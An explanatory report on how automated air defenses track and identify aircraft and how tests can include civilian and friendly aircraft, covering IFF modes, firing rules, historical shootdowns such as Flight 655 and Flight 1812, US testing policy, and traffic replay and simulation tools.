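# Representing civilian and friendly aircraft in tests of automated air defenses

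## How an air defense decides what an aircraft is

An air defense is a network of radars, command posts and weapons that monitors an area of sky and shoots down aircraft and missiles that attack targets below. Most modern air defenses are partly automated. Computers turn radar echoes into a picture of the sky, label the objects in it, rank them by danger and, in some systems and modes, launch the interceptor. These steps are automated because a missile attack can leave a crew too little time to do them all by hand.

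Many of the objects in that picture are no threat. A benign aircraft is any civilian, friendly or neutral aircraft that the air defense must not engage, such as an airliner on its usual route or a fighter returning home with a failed transponder. Air defenses have shot down such aircraft. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen in total. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian missile unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737-800, killing all 176 people aboard.

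In all of these cases the missiles worked, but crews and machines had already misidentified the aircraft. A test that counts only how many attackers an air defense destroys will miss this kind of failure. The test also has to check whether the system holds fire when the evidence about an aircraft is incomplete or wrong.

Among public documents, American ones describe the steps of the decision most fully. The U.S. Army's field manual on air and missile defense (2020) lists them as surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess. Other services use different words for much the same actions. The settings of particular systems are mostly not public. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (2023), a manual that all the American services share, covers aircraft identification, but some of its appendices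 are on a classified network.

### From an echo to a track

In a hypothetical example, an airliner on a scheduled flight climbs out of a coastal airport. Its route passes close to a port that a missile battery protects.

The battery's radar sends out pulses, and one of them bounces off the airliner. If the echo is strong enough, the receiver registers a detection, which gives little more than a position and a time. Birds or rough seas can produce one too, so software, or sometimes an operator, has to evaluate detections before they become a track. A track is the system's running estimate of one object's position, course, speed and altitude, kept under a track number. At each new scan, the software predicts the airliner's current position, searches nearby for a new echo and corrects the estimate.

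People do little at this stage unless something goes wrong. They have already chosen where to put the radar and which sector it covers, and they can start, drop or merge tracks by hand. Data links then send the track to other units. Some of those units detect the same airliner on their own radars and must agree that it is one object with one track number.

Every later step in the chain applies to the track and only indirectly to the aircraft. When an operator marks the airliner as neutral, the system attaches that label to the track number. If the system then mistakenly assigns the number to another object, the label goes with it.

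### The IFF question and what a reply is worth

The battery also has an interrogator, a radio that sends a coded query on 1030 MHz. A transponder aboard the aircraft replies on 1090 MHz. This system is called identification friend or foe (IFF), and civil air traffic control uses the same two frequencies. The formats of the queries and replies are called modes.

| Mode | Users | What the reply gives |
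|---|---|---|
| 1 | Military | A two-digit mission code |
| 2 | Military | A four-digit code for the unit |
| 3 (civil name: A) | Military and civil | A four-digit code that an air traffic controller assigns |
| C | Military and civil | Pressure altitude |
| 4 | Military | Proof that the transponder holds the right encryption key, and nothing else |
| 5 | Military | Encrypted replacement for Mode 4, with room for data such as country of origin and a platform number |
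| S | Mainly civil | An answer to a question addressed to one aircraft, with altitude and other data |

ADS-B grew out of Mode S. An aircraft using it broadcasts its identity and satellite-derived position, unencrypted, without needing to be interrogated.

Mode 4 dates from the 1960s. According to RTX, which sells IFF equipment, the responsible American office stopped generating Mode 4 keys in June 2020 and required all systems to convert to Mode 5. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a 2014 assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes a Mode 5 feature that matters for benign aircraft. This "lethal interrogation" is a final query, sent just before weapon release, that draws a reply even from a transponder in standby. After a joint exercise in 2013, DOT&E found that Patriot and Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air-defense system, both still needed to improve their use of the feature.

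A valid Mode 4 or Mode 5 reply is good evidence, but not proof, that an aircraft is friendly. The transponder can produce the reply only with the current key, which friendly forces guard. However, the Defense Science Board (1996), a committee that advises the Pentagon, recorded a concern that even a fairly unsophisticated adversary might get around the encryption then in use. A genuine reply can also be assigned to the wrong track when two aircraft fly close together.

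A missing reply is much weaker evidence. A friendly aircraft may fail to reply because its transponder has failed, its crew loaded the wrong key, its own body is blocking the antenna, or the interrogator is at fault. The older waveform was also prone to interference and to stray reflections of the signal. The Defense Science Board took a missing reply to mean "not a friend, but not necessarily a hostile", but these failures mean the aircraft could still be a friend. An airliner carries no military transponder, so it never answers an encrypted question, even when all the equipment works.

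An aircraft's failure to answer a Mode 5 interrogation is weak evidence that it is hostile. In an invented example, a battery holds 100 tracks: 60 civil aircraft, 38 friendly military aircraft and 2 hostile ones. The base rate, the share of all tracks that are hostile, is 2 percent. Suppose friendly transponders fail to answer one time in twenty. When the battery interrogates every aircraft, about 36 friends reply. That leaves 64 silent tracks, of which 60 are civil, 2 are friendly and 2 are hostile, so the chance that a silent track is hostile is about 3 percent, up from 2. Silence doesn't help distinguish an airliner from an attacker, because neither ever answers. Without the civil traffic, only 4 tracks would be silent, and half of them would be hostile.

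A civil transponder reply does not prove that an aircraft is civilian. A Mode 3 code is four unencrypted digits that the crew dials in, and any aircraft with a transponder can send one. Military aircraft carry the civil modes too, since they share airspace with other traffic. This mattered in 1988, when the Vincennes picked up a civil reply from Flight 655 but the officer in charge of air defense knew that Iranian military aircraft also sent civil codes, according to Cox (2018) in *The Fog of War*. The lack of a civil reply proves just as little, since a fair share of light aircraft have no altitude-reporting transponder because of the cost, according to a radar handbook reposted by RF Cafe.

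A civil transponder code is still useful when combined with other evidence. An attacker can easily copy the four digits, but it is harder to also match a scheduled flight's route, climb and departure time. The Defense Science Board pointed out that the civil transponder is the only case in which a potential neutral victim has paid for a means to identify itself. It counted about 183,000 civil transponders and about 14,500 military ones, and argued that armed forces should at least make sure that their interrogators work well.

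### From evidence to a label

Identification is the label a track receives, such as friend, neutral, unknown or hostile. Classification is the judgment of what kind of object the track represents, such as an airliner, fighter, drone or missile. An object's classification does not determine its identification, since two countries at war may fly the same fighter.

IFF is one input among several. Radar can help to tell one type of aircraft from another, because the spinning blades inside a jet engine leave a pattern in the echo. Receivers can detect the aircraft's own radar. This evidence can suggest that an aircraft is hostile, which a missing IFF reply cannot, though the evidence is also statistical. The Defense Science Board describes a process that combines all the sources into a declaration of friendly, hostile, neutral or "don't know", and only then applies the rules for firing.

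Air defenses also use an aircraft's position to identify it. An airspace control measure is a published route, altitude, zone or time that air defenses use to know where friendly aircraft should be. Under what the American military calls procedural identification, a crew assumes that an aircraft is friendly while it follows these measures. If it breaks them and nothing else positively identifies it, the crew may assume that it is hostile. The procedure therefore protects an airliner on its route even though it sends no encrypted reply, but begins to count against it if it leaves the route to avoid a thunderstorm.

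A machine can do the whole identification step, usually with an identification matrix, a logic tree that labels each track by working through a series of questions. Patriot and Aegis can both run such a tree automatically. This saves time when there are many aircraft, but it can also mislabel an airliner before anyone has looked at it. Commanders approve the criteria beforehand, and an operator at the console can question or change a label. Some forces also apply one track's label to others that seem to be flying in formation with it, so a benign aircraft that passes too near an enemy could get the enemy's label.

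Militaries choose how much evidence to require before firing on an aircraft. In the 1991 Gulf War, American rules for air-to-air combat required all of the following before a pilot could fire: no friendly reply, a positive sign that the target was hostile, and confirmation from another source such as a radar aircraft. The Defense Science Board reports that friendly fire destroyed no aircraft in that war, but that the F/A-18 could not take part in air-to-air combat because it lacked the equipment to satisfy the rules. The record is weaker evidence about missile units on the ground, because Iraq mounted no significant air attack and those units could stay under restrictive orders throughout. The board noted a common view that friendly losses might have been serious if Iraqi aircraft had forced the missile crews to fire freely.

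### Who may fire, and under what orders

Once the airliner has been labeled, rightly or wrongly, the system evaluates the threat. Software extends the track's course and speed to estimate which defended place the aircraft is heading for and when it will arrive, and then proposes a launcher. These estimates depend on geometry, and an airliner whose route crosses the port can look much like an aircraft on its way to bomb it. Threat evaluation will therefore not catch a mistaken label, and it may make an airliner wrongly labeled hostile look like an urgent threat.

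Someone must also have the authority to fire. Under centralized control, the battery asks a higher headquarters for permission to engage each track, as American forces normally do for aircraft. Under decentralized control, the headquarters monitors the battery and intervenes only in exceptional cases, for instance to stop an attack on a friendly aircraft. Lower-level units also tend to have more authority over faster or smaller threats. In one American arrangement, a short-range unit may decide for itself whether to engage cruise missiles and drones, a missile battery may decide on ballistic missiles, and a headquarters above them decides on aircraft. A wrong classification can therefore change who decides. If the software mistakes a friendly fighter for a missile, the decision may fall to a crew with fewer sources of information and much less time.

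All of them act within rules of engagement, which are a commander's directives on when forces may start or continue to fight. These rules may forbid, for example, a shot across a border or at a target that nobody can see. A unit always keeps its right to defend itself against a hostile act or clear hostile intent.

Weapon control orders are shorter and change more often. Army Study Guide, a training site for American soldiers, lists three. "Weapons free" allows fire at any aircraft not positively identified as friendly. "Weapons tight" allows fire only at aircraft positively identified as hostile. "Weapons hold" forbids fire except in self-defense or on a formal order.

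Weapons tight protects an airliner labeled "unknown", but weapons free, read literally, allows a crew to fire on any aircraft not labeled "friendly", including one labeled "unknown" or "neutral". The airliner's safety then depends on the rules of engagement and the published routes. Weapons hold still allows fire in self-defense, and a crew that has mistaken an airliner for an attacker will believe that it is defending itself.

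Stricter firing rules reduce friendly fire but increase losses to the enemy, a trade-off the Defense Science Board drew as a pair of curves. When the rules forbid all fire, a force kills none of its own people but loses many to the enemy. As the rules loosen, losses to the enemy fall and losses to friendly fire rise, and the total is lowest somewhere in between. Better identification lowers the friendly-fire curve, which lets a commander loosen the rules safely. A battery that is switched off would spare every airliner, so a test record of held fire is meaningful only if the same settings also stop real attackers.

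### How much the machine does

Engagement doctrine is the set of preset rules a system uses to label tracks, recommend firing, or fire. How much of this the system does without human involvement varies between systems, and often between modes of the same system.

Some systems recommend firing on a track and wait for the operator's decision. Others fire unless someone intervenes in time. A third kind fires without anyone reviewing the particular shot, and people are involved only beforehand, when they write the rules and switch the mode on. Writers on autonomous weapons often call these arrangements human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop.

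If an airliner is mistaken for a threat and a distracted crew does nothing, a system that only recommends firing will not shoot, but one that fires unless stopped will shoot the airliner down.

These descriptions cover only the last step, and a system can require human approval there while automating everything else. An operator may have to approve every launch but isn't checking much if they see only a symbol that the software has already marked hostile and have a few seconds to respond. A test report that states only "a human approved the engagement" therefore omits what the human knew and which labels the machine had assigned. It helps to count any decision to fire at a benign aircraft as a wrongful engagement, even if the missile misses, because the decision process has the same fault either way.

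In American military usage, "autonomous operation" means that a battery has lost all contact with its headquarters and its commander has taken over responsibility for firing. The term does not refer to automation, and such a battery may have very little of it. The battery lacks outside information, such as a call from someone who knows that an airliner left late.

### Four ways the evidence can be bad

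The word "misidentification" covers at least four different situations, and a test needs to keep them apart.

An aircraft's identity is unknown when the evidence supports no other label. For example, if an airliner's transponder has failed and the battery has no flight schedule, "unknown" is the correct answer, and treating "unknown" as "hostile" would be a mistake. A sound system keeps gathering evidence as long as it safely can.

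Wrong identity means that the system or its crew has settled on the wrong label even though nobody sent false data. In the case of Flight 655, an interrogator probably received a genuine military reply from a fighter on the ground, and an operator attached it to the airliner that had just taken off. The test checks whether the system or crew corrects the label when later evidence, such as a steady climb along a civil route, contradicts it.

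The data an aircraft broadcasts to identify itself can be false at the source. An attacker can deliberately broadcast an airliner's identity. Interference with GNSS (satellite navigation systems such as GPS) can also shift an airliner's computed position by many kilometers, and ADS-B then broadcasts the error through no fault of the crew. An air defense system therefore cannot simply trust what an aircraft transmits or treat every false broadcast as a hostile act. It has to compare the broadcast with its own radar.

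A track is faulty when its running estimate no longer describes one real object. For example, two aircraft may cross and their track numbers swap, or two radars may disagree and one airliner appears as two. Even perfect identity evidence can then end up on the wrong aircraft. The system's best chance of catching the fault is to detect a jump in speed or altitude that no aircraft could make.

One fault can lead to another, as when a swapped track number gives an airliner the wrong identity. But a scenario designer has to introduce each fault at a different point, in the transponder, the operator's display, the broadcast or the tracking software, and success against one fault is weak evidence of success against the others. A battery could hold fire in a hundred scenarios where airliners send no transponder signal and still shoot at the first airliner whose track number is swapped.

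## Where benign aircraft appear in air-defense tests

Testing an air defense against these faults requires benign aircraft for it to track. Testers can use live flights on a range, hardware-in-the-loop tests (in which real equipment receives simulated radar or network signals), simulations without real equipment, or silent operation, in which the system tracks real air traffic but has no authority to fire. Militaries publish little about how they set up such tests, so the table below is mostly inferred from how the equipment works.

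| Setting | Benign aircraft that can be present | What is real | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live flights on a range | Friendly military aircraft, or crewed aircraft playing airliners; near live missiles, only drones | Echoes, transponder replies, data links, weather, crew | Scheduled traffic, large numbers, cheap repetition |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Any kind and number, all scripted | The air-defense equipment and often its crew | Any behavior that nobody put into the model |
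| Full simulation | Any kind and number, all scripted | Only recorded data that testers feed in | The equipment's own faults and usually the crew |
| Silent operation | Whatever happens to fly past | All signals, the equipment and the crew | Attackers and the power to fire |

Live flights provide the most realistic friendly aircraft. A pilot can switch off the transponder, load an expired key or leave the assigned route, and the radar still receives a real echo. A military transport can stand in for an airliner by climbing steadily and sending a civil code. Live flights also expose mistakes that testers would not think to simulate. DOT&E reported that Aegis could not come online at the start of the 2013 exercise on Mode 5 because the published instructions for starting its interrogator were wrong. A simulation would probably have assumed a working interrogator. But every aircraft needs fuel,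 a crew and time on the range, and reproducing busy civil traffic would take dozens of aircraft.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, an airliner is a scripted route plus a model of the signals it would produce. If a generator feeds artificial echoes into the radar's receiver, the battery has to detect the airliner and form a track, as it would in the field. If the generator instead sends finished tracks over the data link, the battery skips those steps, and two track numbers will swap only if a tester scripts the swap. The advantage of this setting is that testers can place an airliner directly behind an attacker, repeat the run fifty times and change one detail each time.

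A full simulation replaces the battery with software as well, so it can run thousands of scenarios cheaply. The results depend on how accurately the software copies the battery. If engineers build the copy from design documents, it will lack any faults that programmers introduced when they wrote the real code. The simulation also often represents the crew with a simple assumption, such as a fixed delay before someone approves a launch. Simulation is most useful for finding troublesome combinations of route, timing and missing data, which testers can then repeat on real equipment.

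Silent operation exposes the system to unscripted airliner traffic, including flights that leave late, divert around storms, or send the wrong transponder code. Errors are easy to count because almost none of the passing aircraft are attackers in peacetime, so nearly every "hostile" label is a mistake. The lack of attackers is also the method's weakness. Testers could add simulated ones to the live picture, provided that they have physically disconnected the launchers, but the crew would still know that it cannot fire.

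### The loss of Siberia Airlines Flight 1812

Range safety rules keep civil aircraft away from live firing, and an accident in 2001 shows why. On 4 October, Siberia Airlines Flight 1812, a Tupolev Tu-154M, was flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk. It was over the Black Sea at 36,000 feet, on an established airway, while Ukrainian forces held a live-fire exercise in Crimea. According to the Aviation Safety Network, a missile from an S-200 battery missed its target drone and homed in on the airliner, killing all 66 passengers and 12 crew. BreakingNews.ie reported that the chairman of Russia's investigating commission said the missile flew 154 miles in 220 seconds and exploded 15 yards above the aircraft.

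According to an early American assessment, another missile had already destroyed the drone, and the S-200 missile flew on instead of destroying itself. Ukrainian defense officials denied responsibility, and *Ukraine* (2001), a CIA intelligence brief written six days after the crash, described them as refusing to back down. The head of Ukraine's Security Council then conceded that an unintentional hit was possible, ABC News reported in *Russian and Ukrainian Officials*. Ukraine's president confirmed the shootdown ten days after the crash, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' *Crash of a Tupolev TU-154M in the in Black Sea*.

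The Interstate Aviation Committee, the Moscow-led body that investigated the crash, concluded that a Ukrainian missile brought the aircraft down. Ukraine paid $200,000 for each victim without accepting legal responsibility, and a Ukrainian court later ruled that Russian investigators had not proved that a missile was the cause, as The Moscow Times reported in *Ukrainian Court Decides Missile Not Behind Crash*. The American assessment and the Ukrainian president's admission support the committee, so a stray missile is by far the most likely explanation.

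On that account, nobody at the battery mistook Flight 1812 for an attacker. The missile found the airliner by itself after launch, so a larger closed area, rather than better identification on the ground, would have saved the airliner. The closed area has to allow for how far a missile can fly after losing its target. In this case that was about 250 kilometers, and a circle of that radius is more than three-quarters the size of the United Kingdom. A range can shrink the area by closing only the sector in the direction of fire, but few countries have that much empty airspace. Ukraine reportedly banned tests of several types of missile for seven years afterward.

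### What a cleared sky takes out of a test

Clearing the sky for a live-fire test also removes the most dangerous condition for benign aircraft. In a war, a battery with live missiles may have to pick out an attacker among airliners. Airliners are present during silent operation, but the battery cannot fire. Testers can therefore combine live missiles with airliners only by simulating at least one of them.

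This may not be a great loss for the automated part of the decision. A wrongful engagement is a decision to fire, so testers can record it without launching anything. If the artificial signals are close enough to real ones, the software will process them the same way. People are harder to test like this because a crew in a laboratory knows that no passengers will die if it fires and that no bomb will fall on it if it waits.

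A cleared range can also make weak evidence look strong. If everything in the sky is either a target or a friendly participant with a working transponder, an aircraft that does not reply to an IFF signal is very probably a target, whereas in the earlier example with civil traffic it was very probably not one. Engineers who tune identification rules on range data, or crews who train there, could learn to trust a missing reply far too much.

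Drones could partly close this gap, since a range can fly them near live missiles. *Aerial Targets*, a Defense Science Board report (Delaney and Williams, 2005), reports about 750 target flights a year on American ranges. In one recent year, missiles and crashes destroyed 197 targets, so most flights ended with the target intact. A drone playing a benign aircraft should normally come back too, unless the air defense fails the test by hitting it.

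Suitable drones are hard to find. The only full-sized target in 2005 was a converted F-4 fighter, which cost about $2.3 million. It could stand in for a friendly fighter with a dead transponder but not for an airliner, because some details of a radar echo depend on the size and shape of the airframe. The United States had no drone version of a large bomber or transport, and Delaney and Williams thought that the cost of one was "probably just too high". Their four main concerns were a new fighter-sized target, supersonic missile targets, shared control systems and central management, none of which was about aircraft that an air defense should spare.

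### Joint identification exercises

American forces have held large exercises focused on identification. The All Service Combat Identification Evaluation Team (ASCIET) ran them in the 1990s and became the Joint Combat Identification Evaluation Team (JCIET) in October 2000. An Army article on the 1995 event, republished by the Federation of American Scientists, describes it as joint training combined with data collection. The evaluators studied identification equipment and methods and did not grade the operators.

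According to the U.S. Navy's *Joint Combat Identification Evaluation Team* (2003), a budget document, the evaluators analyzed command systems, displays, voice and data links, identification equipment and decisions to fire to find the causes of fratricide, or fire on one's own side. They also examined missed opportunities to shoot, so a force could not look safe simply by holding fire.

*Team evaluates combat identification*, by Small and Gresback, describes an exercise with nearly 2,000 participants that concentrated on systems that report different coordinates for the same target. The organizers gave the example of a radar aircraft and a drone whose positions for one ground target are a kilometer apart. Analysts then traced the inconsistent data to its cause. Two air-defense radars can likewise report different positions for the same airliner.

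*Joint Combat Identification Evaluation Team*, a later budget document, describes JCIET's mission as reducing the risk of fratricide and other friendly fire, and puts its cost at about $14.5 million for 2004. An exercise can serve that mission without including any airliners. Friendly aircraft follow the same plan as the missile crews, carry military transponders and can be told about a problem by radio. An airliner has none of these protections, so success with friendly aircraft is only weak evidence of success with civil ones.

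The Bold Quest exercises later addressed similar questions. The 2008 event concentrated on how air and ground units identify each other, according to Airforce Technology, and the 2013 test of Mode 5 also took place during a Bold Quest event. That year, American and allied aircraft flew 272 of 294 planned sorties (single flights by one aircraft) in a mixture of friendly and simulated enemy forces. DOT&E's public assessment does not give the number on each side and mentions no civil or neutral aircraft. DOT&E put the details of the deficiencies in Patriot and Aegis into a classified assessment. The public results therefore concern how well military equipment recognizes friendly forces and do not include the rate at which either system would label an airliner hostile.

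### What American rules require

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. The 2012 version defined "unintended engagement", a central term in the policy, as the use of force that damages "persons or objects that human operators did not intend to be the targets", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. The definition included unacceptable collateral damage. The 2012 version listed jamming, spoofing (sending false signals) and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes.

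This definition covers an airliner that a machine selects by itself, although it refers only to persons and objects. It is less clear whether it covers a crew firing at an airliner after mistaking it for a fighter, because the crew intended to hit that track. A test program that counted only unintended engagements in this narrow sense could leave out a repeat of Flight 655.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, has more detailed requirements. It applies to missile defense but does not mention civilian, neutral or friendly aircraft. It focuses on supervised learning, in which software learns from labeled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test methods for them mature.

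Some of its general requirements could still bring benign aircraft into a test. Test strategies must include simulation to support the testing of "infrequent and dangerous conditions", such as an airliner flying near a battery that is free to fire. Testers must also keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. These data must allow for erroneous inputs and include examples unlike the training data, so an airliner with a corrupted position would fit. However, the Department of Defense manual suggests drawing these data from defense planning scenarios, which are about fighting an enemy. Their writers may have had no reason to include scheduled flights.

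The manual's description of system safety has a similar gap. It gives the example of minimizing accidents, mistakes or misuse that could harm users, equipment or other systems, a list that does not include the passengers of a passing airliner.

Test strategies must also report precision and recall. For the label "hostile", precision is the share of tracks given that label that really are hostile, and recall is the share of hostile tracks that get the label. Precision falls when a system labels airliners as hostile, but it also depends on the proportion of airliners in the test. Suppose a classifier mislabels 2 percent of hostile aircraft and 2 percent of benign ones. In a test with 50 of each, it will on average label 49 hostile aircraft and 1 benign one as hostile, for a precision of 98 percent. In a sky with 2 hostile and 98 benign aircraft, it will label about 2 of each as hostile, and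 precision drops to 50 percent.

The Department of Defense manual calls for operationally representative data, which should rule out an even split between benign and hostile aircraft for a battery near an airport. But it sets no minimum for benign traffic, so test planners have to decide what is representative. DOT&E can challenge their choice in the programs it oversees, though the 2025 cuts to that office leave fewer people to do so.

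The Pentagon also issued two guidebooks in 2025 for developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building a system. *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025) appeared in February, and a guidebook on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) followed in September. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that test-safety policies should take more account of autonomous systems, partly because they pose a different risk to human life than crewed systems. This argument is more convincing for an uncrewed vehicle that might crash on an empty range than for a missile battery, which can kill people far outside the range.

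The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 was still the latest version in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum on 5 June ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The deadline fell in early September. Much of the public argument, including *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), has been about definitions, but a clearer definition of an autonomous weapon would not by itself add airliners to a test.

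Military targeting doctrine also changed. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a revision approved in April 2026 adds material on reducing civilian harm and describes possible systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them. The Pentagon has not released the document, so outsiders cannot check whether the new material covers civil aircraft.

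Other decisions in 2026 aim to field systems faster. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the military would test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Combat would put real airliners near live missiles, but testers could not control the traffic, and they might discover a fault only when the system shot down an airliner. Hegseth also signed a memo on counter-drone weapons that month. He reissued it in November, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, he tells approving officials in the memo to reuse test results from other services and agencies. Reuse saves time when the conditions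 match, but a result from a cleared range is poor evidence for a site beside an airport.

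## Realistic civil air traffic and how much of it a test needs

A battery that will be deployed beside an airport needs testing with the kind of traffic that flies there. To judge whether test traffic is realistic, testers need to name properties that they can compare with records of real flights. The list below is a proposal and does not come from a military standard.

| Property | What testers can compare with real records | Effect of getting it wrong |
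|---|---|---|
| Density | Aircraft in radar view at once, by hour and altitude | Thin traffic rarely causes swapped track numbers |
| Routes | Each flight's distance from its published route | If every flight keeps perfectly to its route, a small detour looks hostile |
| Climb and descent | Vertical speed and airspeed at each altitude | An ordinary steep descent looks like an attack |
| Schedules and delays | Planned against actual departure times | Crews learn to distrust any late flight |
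| Radio behavior | Share of crews that answer a call, and how fast | Silence looks more suspicious than it is |
| Transponder equipment | Share of aircraft with each mode, and with faults | A missing reply looks like strong evidence |
| Rare events | Diversions, emergencies and radio failures per 100,000 flights | The hardest benign cases never occur |

Testers need the traffic count for a specific site and hour, because averages over a large area are a poor guide to local density. *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) reports that on an average day in 2006, American airspace handled more than 50,000 flight-hours of airline traffic and another 74,000 of air taxis and general aviation (private and other non-airline flying). That averages about 5,200 aircraft in the air at any moment. A battery beside a hub airport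 might track dozens of them at 8 a.m. and almost none at 3 a.m.

Transponder codes make some rare events easy to find. Code 7500 signals a hijacking, 7600 a radio failure and 7700 a general emergency. Flightradar24's *Are flights squawking 7700 more often?* reports an average of 36 code-7700 events a week across all the flights the company tracked from late 2022 to early 2024, so a week of traffic recorded around one city would probably contain none. Crews in trouble do not always send the code. When a door plug blew out of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, the pilots were already talking to controllers and never sent 7700.

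Testers can build realistic civil air traffic by replaying recorded flights, simulating flights from schedules, or drawing flights from a statistical model. The best-documented public tools for all three come from civil aviation research. Militaries may use similar tools, but using these particular ones to test a missile battery is a proposal rather than documented practice.

### Replaying recorded flights

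The OpenSky Network is a non-profit archive of transponder signals that volunteers and institutions pick up with their own receivers. It has more than 7,000 registered receivers and holds over 40 trillion Mode S replies, according to *OpenSky Report 2025* (Sun, Olive and colleagues, 2025).

To build a replay, testers choose a place and a period and download the position, altitude and velocity of every flight, second by second. They repair gaps in the tracks and then calculate what the battery's radar would have detected from its location. *Stone Soup* (2025), a study of tracking methods, works through an example of this calculation. It treats the positions broadcast by aircraft over Great Britain as the truth and simulates detections from two fixed points, roughly at Manchester and Heathrow airports. For an air-defense test, testers would also have to add the transponder replies that each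 aircraft would send to the battery's interrogator.

A replay has the advantage of reproducing real delays, detours and holding patterns. Its main weakness is that recorded aircraft cannot react. If the crew under test radios an airliner to turn away, the airliner stays on its recorded path, and the crew may then treat it as hostile for ignoring a warning that real pilots might have obeyed. Testers can reduce this problem by having someone play the pilot on the radio and by letting a simulator take over the aircraft once the crew has called it.

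An ADS-B archive also omits aircraft that do not broadcast. In *OpenSky Report 2021*, Sun, Olive and colleagues (2021) found that about 97 percent of airliners could send ADS-B, but only 68 percent of all aircraft known to the network could, and few general aviation aircraft could. They counted aircraft using Mode S messages, so they would have missed any without a Mode S transponder. A battery has the least evidence about these missing aircraft. Recordings from ordinary radar include them as echoes without a code, but are harder to obtain.

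Other flights are missing because of gaps in receiver coverage. Even a very good receiver reaches only 400 to 500 kilometers, because the Earth's curvature blocks signals from farther away. Coverage is thin over oceans, in sparsely populated areas and across much of the global South. Satellite position reports can fill some of these gaps, but they usually arrive only every 10 to 15 minutes. An airliner flying at 900 kilometers an hour covers 150 to 225 kilometers in that time, so any position the replay shows between two reports is a guess.

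The archive's quality control creates a subtler bias. OpenSky filters out erroneous messages, transmission noise and data that may have been maliciously altered, according to *Classi-Fly* (2019), a study that used the archive to infer aircraft types. This is sensible for most research, but an air-defense test needs some of those faults. Testers can go back to the raw replies, which OpenSky also keeps, or add known faults to the clean data.

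If a replay treats broadcast positions as the truth, its simulated radar echoes always agree with its ADS-B messages, because both come from the same numbers. If interference had shifted an airliner's satellite-derived position by 20 kilometers, the replay would put the radar echo in the wrong place too. Such a test cannot show whether the battery detects when the two disagree.

Peacetime recordings may also misrepresent wartime traffic, because airlines change their routes. Sun and colleagues' map of satellite reports from 2024 shows commercial flights avoiding Sudan and Libya. To represent airspace near a conflict, testers may need to reroute the recorded flights or use more recent recordings.

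### Simulating flights from schedules

A simulator computes each flight from a plan, so the aircraft can respond to events. Hoekstra and Ellerbroek designed BlueSky, a free simulator from Delft University of Technology, for research on air traffic control (*BlueSky ATC Simulator Project*, 2016).

The user writes a plain text file of timed commands. One command creates an aircraft with a type, position, heading, altitude and speed. Others set its origin and destination and add waypoints, each with an optional altitude and speed. In Hoekstra and Ellerbroek's example, a Boeing 737-800 bound from Amsterdam to Madrid appears at the start, and a Boeing 747 appears ten seconds later and then changes heading twice. The software models an autopilot and a flight management system, and calculates each aircraft's path from performance data for its type. In 2016, an ordinary computer could run 600 to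 800 aircraft at once. Conversion tools exist for European flight-plan data, so testers do not have to type every flight by hand.

This approach suits questions about cause, because a tester can run the same morning twice and change only one thing, such as delaying one departure by 40 minutes. The tester can also specify that an airliner turns 30 seconds after a radio call, turns the wrong way, or never hears the call. But the simulator does not supply the odds of those responses. If testers make every pilot answer promptly, the test leaves out one of the main reasons a benign aircraft can look hostile.

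Simulated traffic therefore tends to be too orderly. Flights leave on time, follow their routes and climb at the standard rate unless someone adds variation. Real climb rates depend on weight, which airlines do not publish for each flight, and on engine data that manufacturers treat as commercially sensitive. Hoekstra and Ellerbroek note that Eurocontrol's widely used performance models, in the version that BlueSky can read, have weaknesses in how they represent the change in thrust with speed. They proposed estimating performance from large amounts of ADS-B data, which would add real variation but also carry over the gaps in the ADS-B record.

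### Drawing flights from a statistical model

Engineers who design cockpit collision-avoidance systems have a similar problem, because they must show that a warning works in near misses that hardly ever happen. To do this, they use encounter models, which are probabilistic models of how aircraft behave close to one another. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American research center that does much of its work for the armed forces, built the best-known set.

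Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* how engineers build a model of aircraft encounters. They search months of radar tracks for encounters, extract variables such as altitude, speed and turn rate, and fit a Bayesian network to them. A Bayesian network is a set of linked probability tables that records how the variables depend on each other. For instance, high-flying aircraft tend to be faster, so the network should rarely produce a very fast aircraft near the ground. To generate an encounter, the computer draws a starting state from one network. It then draws each later state from a second network, which gives the probabilities for the next moment based on the current one, until the path is complete.

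The models are either correlated or uncorrelated. A correlated model generates both flight paths jointly, because an air traffic controller who keeps two aircraft apart makes their paths depend on each other. An uncorrelated model generates each path separately. MIT Lincoln Laboratory uses the correlated model when both aircraft have transponders and at least one is in contact with a controller. It uses the uncorrelated model when one has no transponder, or when both transmit 1200, the American transponder code for flight by visual rules. The extended correlated model is based on more than 500,000 flight-hours and the uncorrelated one on more than 290,000, according to Airspace Encounter Models' *Technical Documentation*.

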